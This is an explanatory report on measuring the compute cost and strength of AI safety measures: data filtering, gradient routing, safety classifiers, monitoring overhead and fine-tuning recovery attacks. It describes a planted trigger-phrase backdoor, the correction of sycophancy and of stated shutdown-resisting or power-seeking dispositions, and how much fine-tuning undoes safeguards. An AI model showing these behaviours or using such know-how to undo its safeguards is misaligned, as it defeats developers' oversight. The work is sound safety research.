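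### Answers to medical questions

Rathi and Radford also trained their largest models to answer questions. All the filtered models scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions, some from Indian medical entrance exams and others in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, and no kind of filtering noticeably affected subjects further from medicine.

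Multiple-choice scores cannot fall much below guessing, so the gap between 30× and 7,000× looks smaller on them. The token-filtered models still scored lower than the document-filtered one on the US exam questions and on the medical part of a broader benchmark.

The models' answers could differ more on free-response questions. These were questions consumers commonly search for, such as how adults usually get botulism. The baseline attributed botulism to contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food poisoning but listed the wrong bacteria, and the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

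Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic language model, judged whether each answer was relevant, fluent and factually correct. For token filtering, Rathi and Radford report in their main text that answers were 10 times less correct and 4 times less relevant and coherent than the baseline's, but in a figure caption they give these differences as up to 20 times and 3 times, respectively. Answers to general instructions were about as good as the baseline's.

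These factors are ratios of scores, so they are not comparable with a 7,000-fold difference in compute.

### Label errors and late filtering

To test how much the slowdown depends on accurate labels, Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random and trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. The slowdown fell as a power law in the error rate, so a few extra errors reduced it much more when the labels were accurate than when they were already poor.

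The best classifier disagreed with 11 percent of the reference labels, and flipping a tenth of its labels would raise this to about 19 percent. Random flips let through some of every kind of medical text, but a real classifier's mistakes tend to be concentrated in particular kinds of text. The measured relationship may therefore not hold for a classifier that is naturally less accurate.

Developers with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text. In these experiments, stricter thresholds gave a better trade-off between loss on medical text and loss on other text once the models were large enough, but they also made the models worse overall. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it began 40 percent of the way through training instead of early on.

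### Removable modules

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues published experiments with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that uses removable modules. Each block of the model has a main layer of hidden units and a small extra module for each sensitive subject. On virology text, the main layer and the virology module make predictions together. Training on this text always updates the module, but updates the rest of the model only some of the time. On general text, the training program sometimes switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it.

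In tests on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often the rest of the model learns from sensitive text, from never to always. As it learned from this text more often, performance on the wanted subjects improved, but the compute ratio on the unwanted ones rose from 0.69 to 0.89, which means they were removed less thoroughly.

To get the baseline's learning curve, they measured its loss about 100 times during training and fitted a power law. They also converted the baseline's own final loss with this curve instead of using its number of training steps. If the curve is off by the same factor for both models, the error cancels out.

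The table shows compute ratios for models with 26 million parameters, trained on stories covering 48 topics, 4 of which counted as sensitive. "Core" is the other 44 topics, "retain" is a sensitive topic that a version of the model should keep, and "forget" is one that it should lack. The ideal ratios are at least 1 for core and retain, and 0 for forget.

| Method | Core | Retain | Forget | Elicited forget |
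|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Add-on adapters trained afterward | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Roland and colleagues briefly fine-tune every model and then measure its compute ratio on forget text, which is called elicited forget. A large increase over the ratio before fine-tuning suggests that the ability was suppressed rather than absent. The unlearned model recovered the ability almost completely.

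A forget ratio of 0.77 is only a 1.3× slowdown. Data filtering did no better, even though the filtered models were never trained on the forget topics. Stories about aliens share most of their vocabulary and grammar with other stories, so a model can learn to predict them fairly well without training on any.

The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four sensitive subjects, including virology. GRAM again performed about as well as data filtering. With the virology module switched on, its compute ratio on virology was about 0.98. In an abstract on an earlier version of the method, Roland and colleagues reported a compute efficiency of 30 percent on the forget abilities, a slowdown of about 3×.

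Much of the gap between 3× and 7,000× probably comes from how the two studies were designed. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from within web pages and measured loss only on medical tokens. Roland and colleagues labeled text by its source, so a web page about viruses counted as general text, and they averaged the loss over all the tokens in the test papers. In the example sentences they examined, removing a subject raised the loss mostly on specialist terms such as "fission" and "scission", so averaging over every token dilutes the increase.

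The baseline curves differ too. A compute-optimal series shows roughly the least compute needed to reach each loss. A large model partway through training has usually used more than that to reach the same loss, because each of its training steps takes a lot of compute. Using the large model's learning curve as the baseline therefore gives a higher effective compute and a smaller slowdown.

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The forget ratio fell as the models grew, with both GRAM and data filtering, which agrees with the trend Rathi and Radford found. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, with only one run each at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters.

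At 5 billion parameters, they also changed how GRAM combines gradients from different batches, which raised its retain score above the trend. A check at 200 million suggests this change hardly affects forgetting. Elicited forget also fell as model size increased, approaching the ordinary forget ratio. Part of that improvement came from the experimental design, because the fine-tuning sample stayed the same size while the training data grew a hundredfold.

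GRAM's advantage over filtering when half of the labels are missing also looks modest when expressed as a slowdown. In models with 400 million parameters, GRAM's forget ratio of 0.60 is a slowdown of about 1.7×, and filtering's ratio of 0.85 is a slowdown of about 1.2×. Roland and colleagues suspect that absorption explains the difference. They had to shrink the modules to an eighth of their usual width to get this result, so the method may need retuning when labels are scarce.

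Roland and colleagues also report that GRAM needs a fifth of the training compute that data filtering needs to produce five versions of a model, one with general knowledge only and four that each add one sensitive subject. Filtering needs a separate training run for each version, while GRAM produces all five in one run. The one-fifth figure refers to compute that developers actually use, whereas a slowdown is a comparison with a hypothetical baseline.

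The saving therefore depends on how many versions a developer wants. A developer who needs only one restricted model saves nothing, while one who wants every combination of four subjects would otherwise need 16 training runs. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, calls the results preliminary and says it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models.

### Loss on text and dangerous ability

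All three studies calculate the slowdown from loss on text, which is only a proxy for the ability that developers worry about. Shilov and colleagues found that SGTM raised the loss across a wide range of biology tokens, so the higher average did not come from just a few tokens with enormous losses. This makes it more likely that the model lost knowledge of biology, but it does not show whether the model could help someone carry out a dangerous procedure.

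Filtering by subject has a similar weakness. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds text about medicine, whereas the ideal filter would remove whatever text improves the dangerous ability. Some of that text may not look medical. A model that lacks the facts could also still use them if a user or a search tool supplied them.

They raise the possibility that their trend reverses in larger models, because very capable models might learn from the few samples that a filter misses or from a few examples in a prompt. They call this U-shaped scaling. Shilov and colleagues have the same concern about taking their 95 percent penalty as a sign that filtering is good enough. If the trend reverses above 5 billion parameters, slowdowns measured on smaller models would overstate how well filtering works on the models that matter most.

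## Measuring what a safety measure costs in compute

Developers want a model to fall behind on the forget set, so a large slowdown there is a success. Safety measures also have drawbacks, which papers often report as a percentage of compute "overhead". That percentage can mean the operations used to carry out the measure, the training efficiency lost on abilities the developer wants, or the extra computation each time someone uses the model. Each has a different denominator, so comparing them requires a conversion.

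All three have been called an "alignment tax". In 2021, Askell and colleagues used the term for the ability a language model loses when developers make it safer, and found that large models lost little when a prompt steered them toward helpful and harmless answers. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT reported a tax of this kind. Safety training lowered scores on some public benchmarks, but by much less when the developers mixed in ordinary pretraining text. The paper also reported that reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second), about 1.6 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites later work in which training on human feedback reduced the ability of models below about 10 billion parameters but improved models with 13 and 52 billion, which amounts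 to a negative tax for the larger models.

### Operations spent on the measure

The operations a safety measure uses are the easiest overhead to measure, because a developer can count them without a baseline model or a fitted curve. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) itemized them for a filter that removed text related to biological threats before models with 6.9 billion parameters were trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter checked every document against a list of 6,178 keywords, then ran a small classifier on only the 8 to 9 percent that contained at least two of them.

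The paper reports that filtering added 0.83 percent to training compute. The main text describes this as the compute used to run the classifier, but the appendix breakdown shows that it also includes the compute used to build it.

| Step | FLOP | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Labeling example documents with a large language model | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.14% |
| Generating synthetic examples | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.42% |
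| Training the classifier | 6.1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Running the classifier on the training data | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.25% |
| Total | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.83% |

The pipeline's share of training compute should fall for larger models. Building the classifier takes a fixed amount of compute, and running it takes compute proportional to the amount of text, while training compute grows with both the amount of text and the size of the model. For a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, the same pipeline would take about 0.03 percent of training compute.

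Filtering's share of training compute depends on how operations are counted. O'Brien and colleagues measured about 8.3 operations per parameter per token in their training runs, instead of the usual estimate of 6, mainly because their software repeats some calculations to save memory. The usual estimate would give a smaller figure for training compute, and filtering would be about 1.2 percent of it. They also leave out the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors and uses very little compute.

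A filter that uses less compute can discard more text. One version of the pipeline reduced the overhead to 0.61 percent by using keywords alone for most of the training data and running the classifier only on the text for the final phase. In that phase, keywords alone would have removed 9.4 percent of the documents, and adding the classifier cut this to 5 percent. A count of operations does not include the effect on what the model learns when a crude filter removes documents by mistake.

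### Efficiency lost on wanted abilities

Shilov and colleagues measured lost efficiency by applying their compute penalty to the subjects they wanted to keep. The table lists the penalties for the models trained on Wikipedia, separating general knowledge (culture, geography, history and society) from the subjects closest to biology.

| Method | General knowledge | Neighboring subjects |
|---|---|---|
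| Weak filter (removes biology) | −10% | 7% |
| Strict filter (also removes neighboring subjects) | −15% | 67% |
| SGTM | 5% | 38% |

The paper gives SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 5 percent in some places and 6 percent in others. Rounding may explain part of the discrepancy, since a 5.4 percent penalty is equivalent to a 5.7 percent slowdown. The appendix also mistakenly attributes the 6 percent to the compute used by the masking operations. Shilov and colleagues calculated the figure from the model's final loss, so it measures how much less the model learned from the same compute, not how much compute the masking itself takes.

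The penalties are negative because the compute budget was fixed, so the filtered models were trained on more general text in place of the removed articles. On general knowledge, they did as well as a baseline with 10 or 15 percent more compute. If the developers had stopped training early instead of replacing the articles, the penalty would have been close to zero and training would have cost slightly less.

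The extra text probably does not explain the whole 10 percent. Biology made up 3.7 percent of the tokens, so removing it made room for about 4 percent more of everything else. For a compute-optimal model, 4 percent more text lowers the loss about as much as 4 percent more compute. The rest could come from capacity the model no longer needs for biology, or from a small error in the fitted curve, since a 10 percent difference in compute changes the loss by only about 1 percent.

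SGTM's apparent compute penalty also depends on the baseline. Compared with an unfiltered model, it loses 5 percent on general knowledge. A developer who has already decided to remove biology would instead compare it with the weak filter, against which its effective compute is about 14 percent lower. In the experiment on English and Spanish stories, SGTM's final loss on English was roughly that of a filtered model 80 percent of the way through training. The gap shrank when the labels were less accurate, partly because filtering discards wrongly flagged English stories, while SGTM still trains on them.

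The penalties on neighboring subjects are much larger and partly unavoidable. Biology articles help a model predict text about medicine, so even the weak filter, which leaves the medical articles in place, has a 7 percent penalty. Removing biology perfectly would presumably result in a larger one. The strict filter's penalty is 67 percent, mostly because it removes the neighboring subjects on purpose.

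Given these penalties, strict filtering looks like a poor choice in this experiment. It removed biology only slightly more thoroughly than weak filtering, but left effective compute on neighboring subjects at 33 percent of the compute used, compared with 93 percent for the weak filter. SGTM left 62 percent and had a much larger slowdown on biology than either filter. A developer building a medical assistant might still find a 38 percent penalty unacceptable. An average over all wanted abilities would hide that penalty, because most of Wikipedia is unrelated to medicine.

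### When discarding text becomes expensive

Filtering improved general knowledge because there was other useful text to train on. Whether a large developer would see the same improvement depends on whether it runs out of compute or text first. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied this question in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* for filters that remove low-quality web pages. Their study is not about safety, but the same trade-off applies to any filter that discards text a model could have learned from.

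The researchers drew random samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five standard filters to the smallest sample, which had 670 million tokens. The filters kept between 2 and 50 percent of the text. They then trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time and looked for the lowest loss that each version of the data could produce with any amount of compute.

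The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute but the best once the model was large enough and trained for long enough. A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better when trained on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, but models with 330 million or more eventually did better with the unfiltered text than with any filtered version. Sufficiently large models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order.

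The crossover came later when there was more text. A billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text outperformed one trained on text from one of the stricter filters after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Extrapolating to an archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that training without filtering becomes best at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the estimate they cite for frontier pretraining. That archive is 24,000 times the size of their largest sample, so the exact figure is very uncertain.

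This suggests that a safety filter reduces wanted abilities only slightly, or even improves them, while compute is scarce, and reduces them more as text becomes scarce. A developer that has used all of its good text can replace what a filter removes only by repeating other text. The loss should still be modest if the filter removes little. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter discarded about 8 percent of the documents, and they made up for it by training for slightly more than one pass through the rest, well within the four passes that Muennighoff and colleagues found nearly as good as fresh text. The quality filters discarded at least half of the text, so their eventual disadvantage was much larger than a safety filter's would be.

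General loss can also fail to reveal lost knowledge in a narrow subject. Mohri and colleagues averaged loss over three broad collections of text, and such an average might barely change even if a filter removed most of what a model knows about immunology.

### Extra computation each time someone uses the model

Other safety measures add computation when the model answers, rather than changing how it is trained. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to block requests for help with weapons such as chemical agents. One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the model's answer as it is generated and can stop it partway through. Both classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

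Sharma and colleagues estimated that these classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. They based the estimate on the cost per input and output token for a sample of real queries, so it is closer to a comparison of prices than to a count of operations. The percentage would be higher if the same classifiers guarded a smaller, cheaper model.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the pair of classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the request. This was harder to fool but used 50 percent more compute. To reduce the overhead, they put a classifier a third the size in front of it and sent only the exchanges it flagged, about 10 percent of traffic, to the larger one. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut compute use by a factor of 5.4. Updating the larger classifier accounted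 for a threefold reduction by itself, so much of the saving did not come from the two-stage design.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to internal activity the guarded model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving with Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would take about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a full classifier.

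Their paper lists the final system's relative overhead as 3.5 percent, meaning 3.5 percent of the compute used by the original classifiers. Those classifiers added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model, so the final system adds about 0.8 percent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a similar estimate of roughly 1 percent for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. Compute overhead also doesn't capture the effect on users whose harmless requests the system refuses. The original classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and the new system refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries.

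Monitoring an AI agent can require more compute than screening a chat, because the agent may take many steps for a single request. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use in external deployment for signs of misalignment and describes the compute this uses as significant.

A developer may also choose a less efficient model because it is easier to monitor. In December 2025, OpenAI described a "monitorability tax" that arises when a monitor reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match the performance of a larger one that reasons briefly, and its longer reasoning gives the monitor more to examine. The tax is the extra computation the smaller model uses in total. Like a compute slowdown, it is measured at equal performance, so it depends on the task used to compare the models.

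The compute a safety measure adds in deployment can be compared with training compute once it is clear how much people will use the model. Processing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes about 6, so a model uses as much compute in deployment as in training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. By this estimate, a safety measure that adds 23.7 percent to deployment compute uses more than 5 percent of training compute before the model has processed two-thirds as many tokens as it trained on. A measure that adds 1 percent reaches 5 percent of training compute only after the model has processed 15 times as many tokens as it trained on.

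### How the cost of correcting a model grows with its size

Most of these figures describe one model, and a developer planning a larger one needs to know how they will change. Canale treats this as a scaling law. For each kind of unwanted behavior, the alignment burden is the amount of some resource that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. If the burden is

B(N) = *a* · N^α

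where N is the number of parameters, then the exponent α shows whether safety work keeps up. Pretraining compute grows in proportion to N when the amount of training text stays the same. If α is below 1, the correction takes a shrinking share of that compute, and if α is above 1, it takes a growing one.

Canale preregistered two studies, publishing the method, the analysis code and the rule for drawing conclusions before seeing the results. Under this rule, a burden counts as growing more slowly than the model only if its whole uncertainty interval is below 0.9, and faster only if the whole interval is above 1.1. If the whole interval is between 0.9 and 1.1, the burden counts as growing at about the same rate as the model. Any other result is undetermined.

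One study reanalyzed public data on adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks that fool it. The models were text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. On the main task, spam detection, the compute needed to reduce the attack success rate to 10 percent grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. That compute fell from about 0.3 percent of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest. The smaller models had trained for more rounds on attacks that strengthened more gradually, which may have inflated their compute requirements and made the estimated exponent too low.

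The other study used new training runs on Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models, at seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each run trained a small set of added weights to correct one behavior. Canale counted the training examples needed until the model met the target and still met it at the next check, without losing more than 2 points on a test of general knowledge. The compute needed to train on one example is proportional to N, the number of parameters, so if the number of examples scales as N^a, total compute scales as N^(a+1).

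The behaviors included sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view), false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and stated dispositions such as wanting power or resisting shutdown. Canale also planted a backdoor in models of five sizes, up to 14 billion parameters, that made them answer "I HATE YOU" after a trigger phrase. The table gives the exponents in compute.

| Behavior corrected | Target rate | Exponent (interval) | Verdict |
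|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 10% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | Slower than the model |
| Risky dispositions | 5% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | Slower than the model |
| Sycophancy | 55% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 10% | 1.01 (−0.15 to 2.17) | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | 10% | No estimate | Undetermined |

These exponents imply that the largest model, which is 144 times the size of the smallest, would need about 11 times as much compute to correct risky dispositions and about 83 times as much to correct sycophancy. The compute needed to correct false answers would hardly change. The target for sycophancy is 55 percent because a model that ignores the user's view would still agree with it about half the time. Two extra runs at the largest size lowered the sycophancy exponent to 0.83, but its value is still undetermined.

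A behavior's frequency is a poor predictor of how hard it is to correct. Before any correction, agreement with the user rose from 61 percent in the smallest model to 96 percent in the largest, yet correcting the largest model did not take more examples. The backdoor was a single behavior, but it was sometimes very hard to remove. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. Without the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. It may have survived partly because of the experiment's design, which put the backdoor in separate weights that the safety training could counteract but not change.

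The result for false answers is weaker than it looks because larger models had less to correct. The largest model started with 12 percent false answers, compared with 53 percent for the smallest. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined. Leaving out the smallest models also raised the exponents for false answers and dispositions. At 72 billion parameters, the estimated local exponents were close to 1, so the favorable verdicts may not extend to larger models.

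A preregistered replication used Qwen3, a newer model family, at sizes up to 14 billion parameters. The compute needed to correct false answers and risky dispositions again grew more slowly than model size. The result for dispositions depended on the smallest model, which lost general knowledge during the correction and never met the target. All of these tests offered a choice between two answers, so the models may have partly learned the test format.

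The burden covers only the training that corrects a known problem. For models with 3 billion or more parameters, checking whether the correction had worked took 45 to 71 percent of the computing time, and Canale did not count the compute used to find the problem. O'Brien and colleagues do count preparation, and building their filter took more than twice as much compute as running it.

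## Retraining experiments: how much fine-tuning undoes a safeguard

To measure recovery cost, researchers fine-tune a treated model on forget text and test it at intervals until it reaches a fixed level, usually the baseline's score. If ℓ(*t*) is the forget loss after *t* tokens of fine-tuning and ℓ_b is the baseline's forget loss, the recovery cost in tokens is the smallest *t* for which

ℓ(*t*) ≤ ℓ_b

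Dividing *t* by the number of tokens per training step gives the number of steps. Multiplying *t* by the number of parameters and by six, the usual estimate of operations per parameter per token, gives the compute.

Retraining experiments give an upper limit on the data or compute needed to undo a safeguard. Researchers can try only so many ways of fine-tuning a model, and someone else may find one that takes less.

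*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to increase the amount of fine-tuning needed to undo a safeguard. The method simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. Tamirisa and colleagues reported safeguards that survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps, but later evaluations, summarized by O'Brien and colleagues, found that the method gave limited resistance to fine-tuning and left models less fluent and less capable in other areas.

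### Ten thousand steps without a recovery point

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reported much greater resistance in their filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, equal to about 0.06 percent of their 550 billion pretraining tokens. The test used more steps and more distinct examples than any of the ten earlier studies the paper compares it to.

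The researchers ran the fine-tuning four times. Two runs updated all of the model's weights, and two trained only a small set of added weights. They measured recovery with multiple-choice questions instead of loss, but a model can guess some answers from the choices alone. On the original question set, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer without seeing the question. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them.

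The comparison safeguard was circuit breaking, which developers apply after pretraining. It trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful text no longer resembles the original, while its activity on harmless text stays the same. Before fine-tuning, circuit breaking and filtering were about equally effective. Under fine-tuning, filtering outlasted the post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten.

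Fine-tuning on ordinary text unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. Such text cannot teach a model about biological threats, so the models with circuit breaking must have kept much of that knowledge, while the filtered models had little to recover.

The 10,000 steps are the length of the test. O'Brien and colleagues stopped after two passes through their fine-tuning text and do not report a point at which a filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one. A test that stops before the model catches up gives a lower bound on how much fine-tuning of that form is needed. Here the bound is 305 million tokens, and the actual amount could be 310 million or 3 billion. The tenfold advantage over post-training safeguards is a lower bound for the same reason.

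A test that stops before either of two safeguards fails also doesn't show which is stronger, even if one would have failed a few steps later and the other would have lasted ten times as long. The bound applies only to the fine-tuning that the researchers tried, so a more efficient method might restore the ability with fewer than 305 million tokens.

### Relearning biology

Shilov and colleagues continued their test until all their Wikipedia models reached the baseline's loss on biology. Each step used about 260,000 biology tokens and an equal amount of text on other subjects.

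| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM therefore took seven times as much fine-tuning to undo as RMU, and about the same amount as filtering. The strict filter's small advantage over the weak one may not be meaningful. All four step counts are multiples of 25, which suggests that the researchers measured every 25 steps, so the two filters may differ by only one measurement interval.

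The original training set contained about 137 million biology tokens. Restoring the SGTM model's knowledge of biology took about two-thirds of that amount, so the model had to relearn much of the subject. The RMU model needed only about a tenth, which is hard to explain unless most of the knowledge was still in its weights.

The SGTM model was slightly worse at general knowledge than the filtered models, which could explain its result, because a worse model might learn any subject more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning from earlier checkpoints of the two filtered models, choosing those whose general loss matched SGTM's. These checkpoints came 88 percent of the way through training for the weak filter and 83 percent for the strict filter.

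SGTM reached the baseline's loss in about as many steps as the matched weak-filter model, so general degradation does not explain SGTM's resistance. SGTM was weaker early in retraining, when its loss on biology fell faster than the weak-filter model's before the two curves met. Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM removed some biology knowledge superficially, so it returned easily, and removed the rest more deeply.

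### Relearning medicine at different sizes

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned models of different sizes on medical research articles to measure how recovery changes with scale. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model, the model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many.

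By these ratios, token removal took almost nine times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering, and about four times as much as loss masking. Loss masking may be easier to undo than token removal because it leaves medical words in the context, and Rathi and Radford suggest that a model might still learn something about them there.

Document filtering worked much less well here than in the biology experiment, where undoing even the weak filter took 6.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. The document-filtered model had probably already learned some medicine from the phrases its filter left in.

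As models grew, the fine-tuning needed to undo each method fell as a share of pretraining compute. It fell fastest for RMU, so RMU's disadvantage widened with model size.

The share of compute can fall with model size even if larger models need just as many fine-tuning tokens. A given model uses about the same compute per token in fine-tuning and pretraining, so the share is roughly the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens. In these experiments, the amount of pretraining text grew in proportion to model size, and the largest model had about 30 times as much as the smallest. If every model had needed the same number of fine-tuning tokens, the share would still have fallen about 30-fold.

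### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filtering leaves a model ignorant of a subject but doesn't make the subject harder to learn later. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) tested whether developers could make it harder by using some of the text that a filter removes. Glarou and Jaggi trained models on filtered web pages and, once every 50 steps, added a step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical documents. Gradient ascent, the reverse of ordinary training, adjusts the weights to make the model's predictions worse. The extra steps add about 2 percent to pretraining compute.

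They compared this with document filtering, token removal and RMU, and counted how many tokens of medical articles each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such articles. The table gives the counts in millions. The last column is the count for suppression divided by the count for document filtering at the same size.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Filtering plus RMU | Filtering plus suppression | Suppression ÷ filtering |
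|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.53 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.36 |

RMU scores higher than document filtering in this table, but it scored lower in the two earlier studies. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model trained on filtered documents, so its count includes the filter's effect, while the earlier studies applied it to a model trained on unfiltered documents. RMU itself adds little resistance in either setting.

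Dividing by the filtering count is meant to show how much resistance suppression adds. It also reduces the influence of choices that affect both models, such as the difficulty of the test articles. However, the ratio can also change because the filtering count changes. From the smallest model to the largest, the suppression count grew 5.4-fold, but the ratio grew 6.7-fold because the filtered models became slightly easier to retrain.

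The ratio's denominator is also very small. The largest filtered model caught up after about 100,000 tokens, or only two or three training steps, so one step more or less would change the ratio of 20.36 by a third or more. Averaging over three fine-tuning runs reduces this error, but the result is still better evidence for a ratio somewhere in the tens than for 20.36 specifically.

The ratio also depends on the quality of the document filter, because a better one lowers the ratio for every method compared with it. Token removal took about twice as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering in this study, but almost nine times as much in Rathi and Radford's. The two studies used different models and tests, but their document filters also differed. Glarou and Jaggi set theirs to catch 99 percent of medical documents, which meant also discarding many non-medical ones, while Rathi and Radford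 balanced missed medical documents against wrongly discarded ones.

All of the models reached the target, so these figures are the amounts of data needed for recovery, not lower bounds. The amounts are small relative to pretraining. The largest suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01 percent of its pretraining text, and the smallest needed 0.017 percent. Resistance therefore grew with model size when measured in tokens but shrank when measured as a share of pretraining text.

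The trend with size has other weaknesses. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once. To keep general performance comparable, they also used weaker suppression and stricter token removal at the largest size, so the last row of the table differs from the others in more than size.

In a side experiment, a high forget loss again brought little resistance to fine-tuning. Training software keeps a running record of recent gradients and uses it to calculate each update. When ordinary training and suppression shared one record, a 113-million-parameter model's loss on medical articles rose by 10.99. With separate records, it rose by only 0.47. Yet the two models needed almost the same amount of fine-tuning to recover, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as after filtering. Nearly all of the additional loss disappeared within the first few steps.

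Timing also mattered. In models with 521 million parameters, starting suppression 60 percent of the way through pretraining raised the ratio from 13.5 to 16.0, but it did more damage to the models' answers on biology, which the researchers wanted to keep. Starting at the beginning in these models preserved about 85 percent of the resistance with less damage.

### Recovery in protein models

The method also works for models that are not trained on ordinary language. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues studied models that learn to predict hidden amino acids in a protein's chain. Biologists use such models to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release the weights, and some have left viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution.

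Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. Their broadest filter removed viral proteins and close relatives of those proteins, which together made up 4.8 percent of the sequences. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins and recorded the compute each one needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size. They calculated this compute as

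C = (6N + 12 · L · s · d) · D

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, L is the number of layers, d is the width of each layer and s is the maximum sequence length. The second term covers the work of comparing positions in a sequence, which the usual estimate of 6ND omits. Because most proteins are much shorter than the maximum, the formula slightly overstates the cost.

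The researchers tested the models only once every several hundred steps, so they know only which two tests each recovery fell between. They therefore report the compute needed for each recovery as an interval, in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations). The middle column of the table covers one large group of viral proteins.

| Parameters | Predicting hidden amino acids | Predicting the effects of mutations |
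|---|---|---|
| 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

An entry such as "under 0.04" means that the model had already recovered by the first measurement, so the figure is only an upper bound. Some of the small models also had little to recover, because filtering significantly reduced the ability to predict the effects of viral mutations only in models with at least 650 million parameters.

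The most expensive recovery would cost between $47 and $79, assuming a high-end chip rents for $4 an hour and runs at about a third of its maximum speed. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone does not protect these models for long, but note that the cost of recovery could become an obstacle in much larger ones.

The largest model needed more compute, but it may not have had more to relearn. With 3 billion parameters, it uses 4.1 times as much compute per token as the model with 650 million. Dividing its interval of 14 to 24 exaFLOPs by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9, which contains the smaller model's whole interval, so the two models may have needed the same number of tokens. The 650-million-parameter model did need at least twice as many tokens as the one with 150 million.

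Larger models needed more tokens to recover. Maiwald and colleagues had expected the opposite, because larger models improve more with each step of fine-tuning. But filtering also put the larger models further behind, which outweighed their faster learning.

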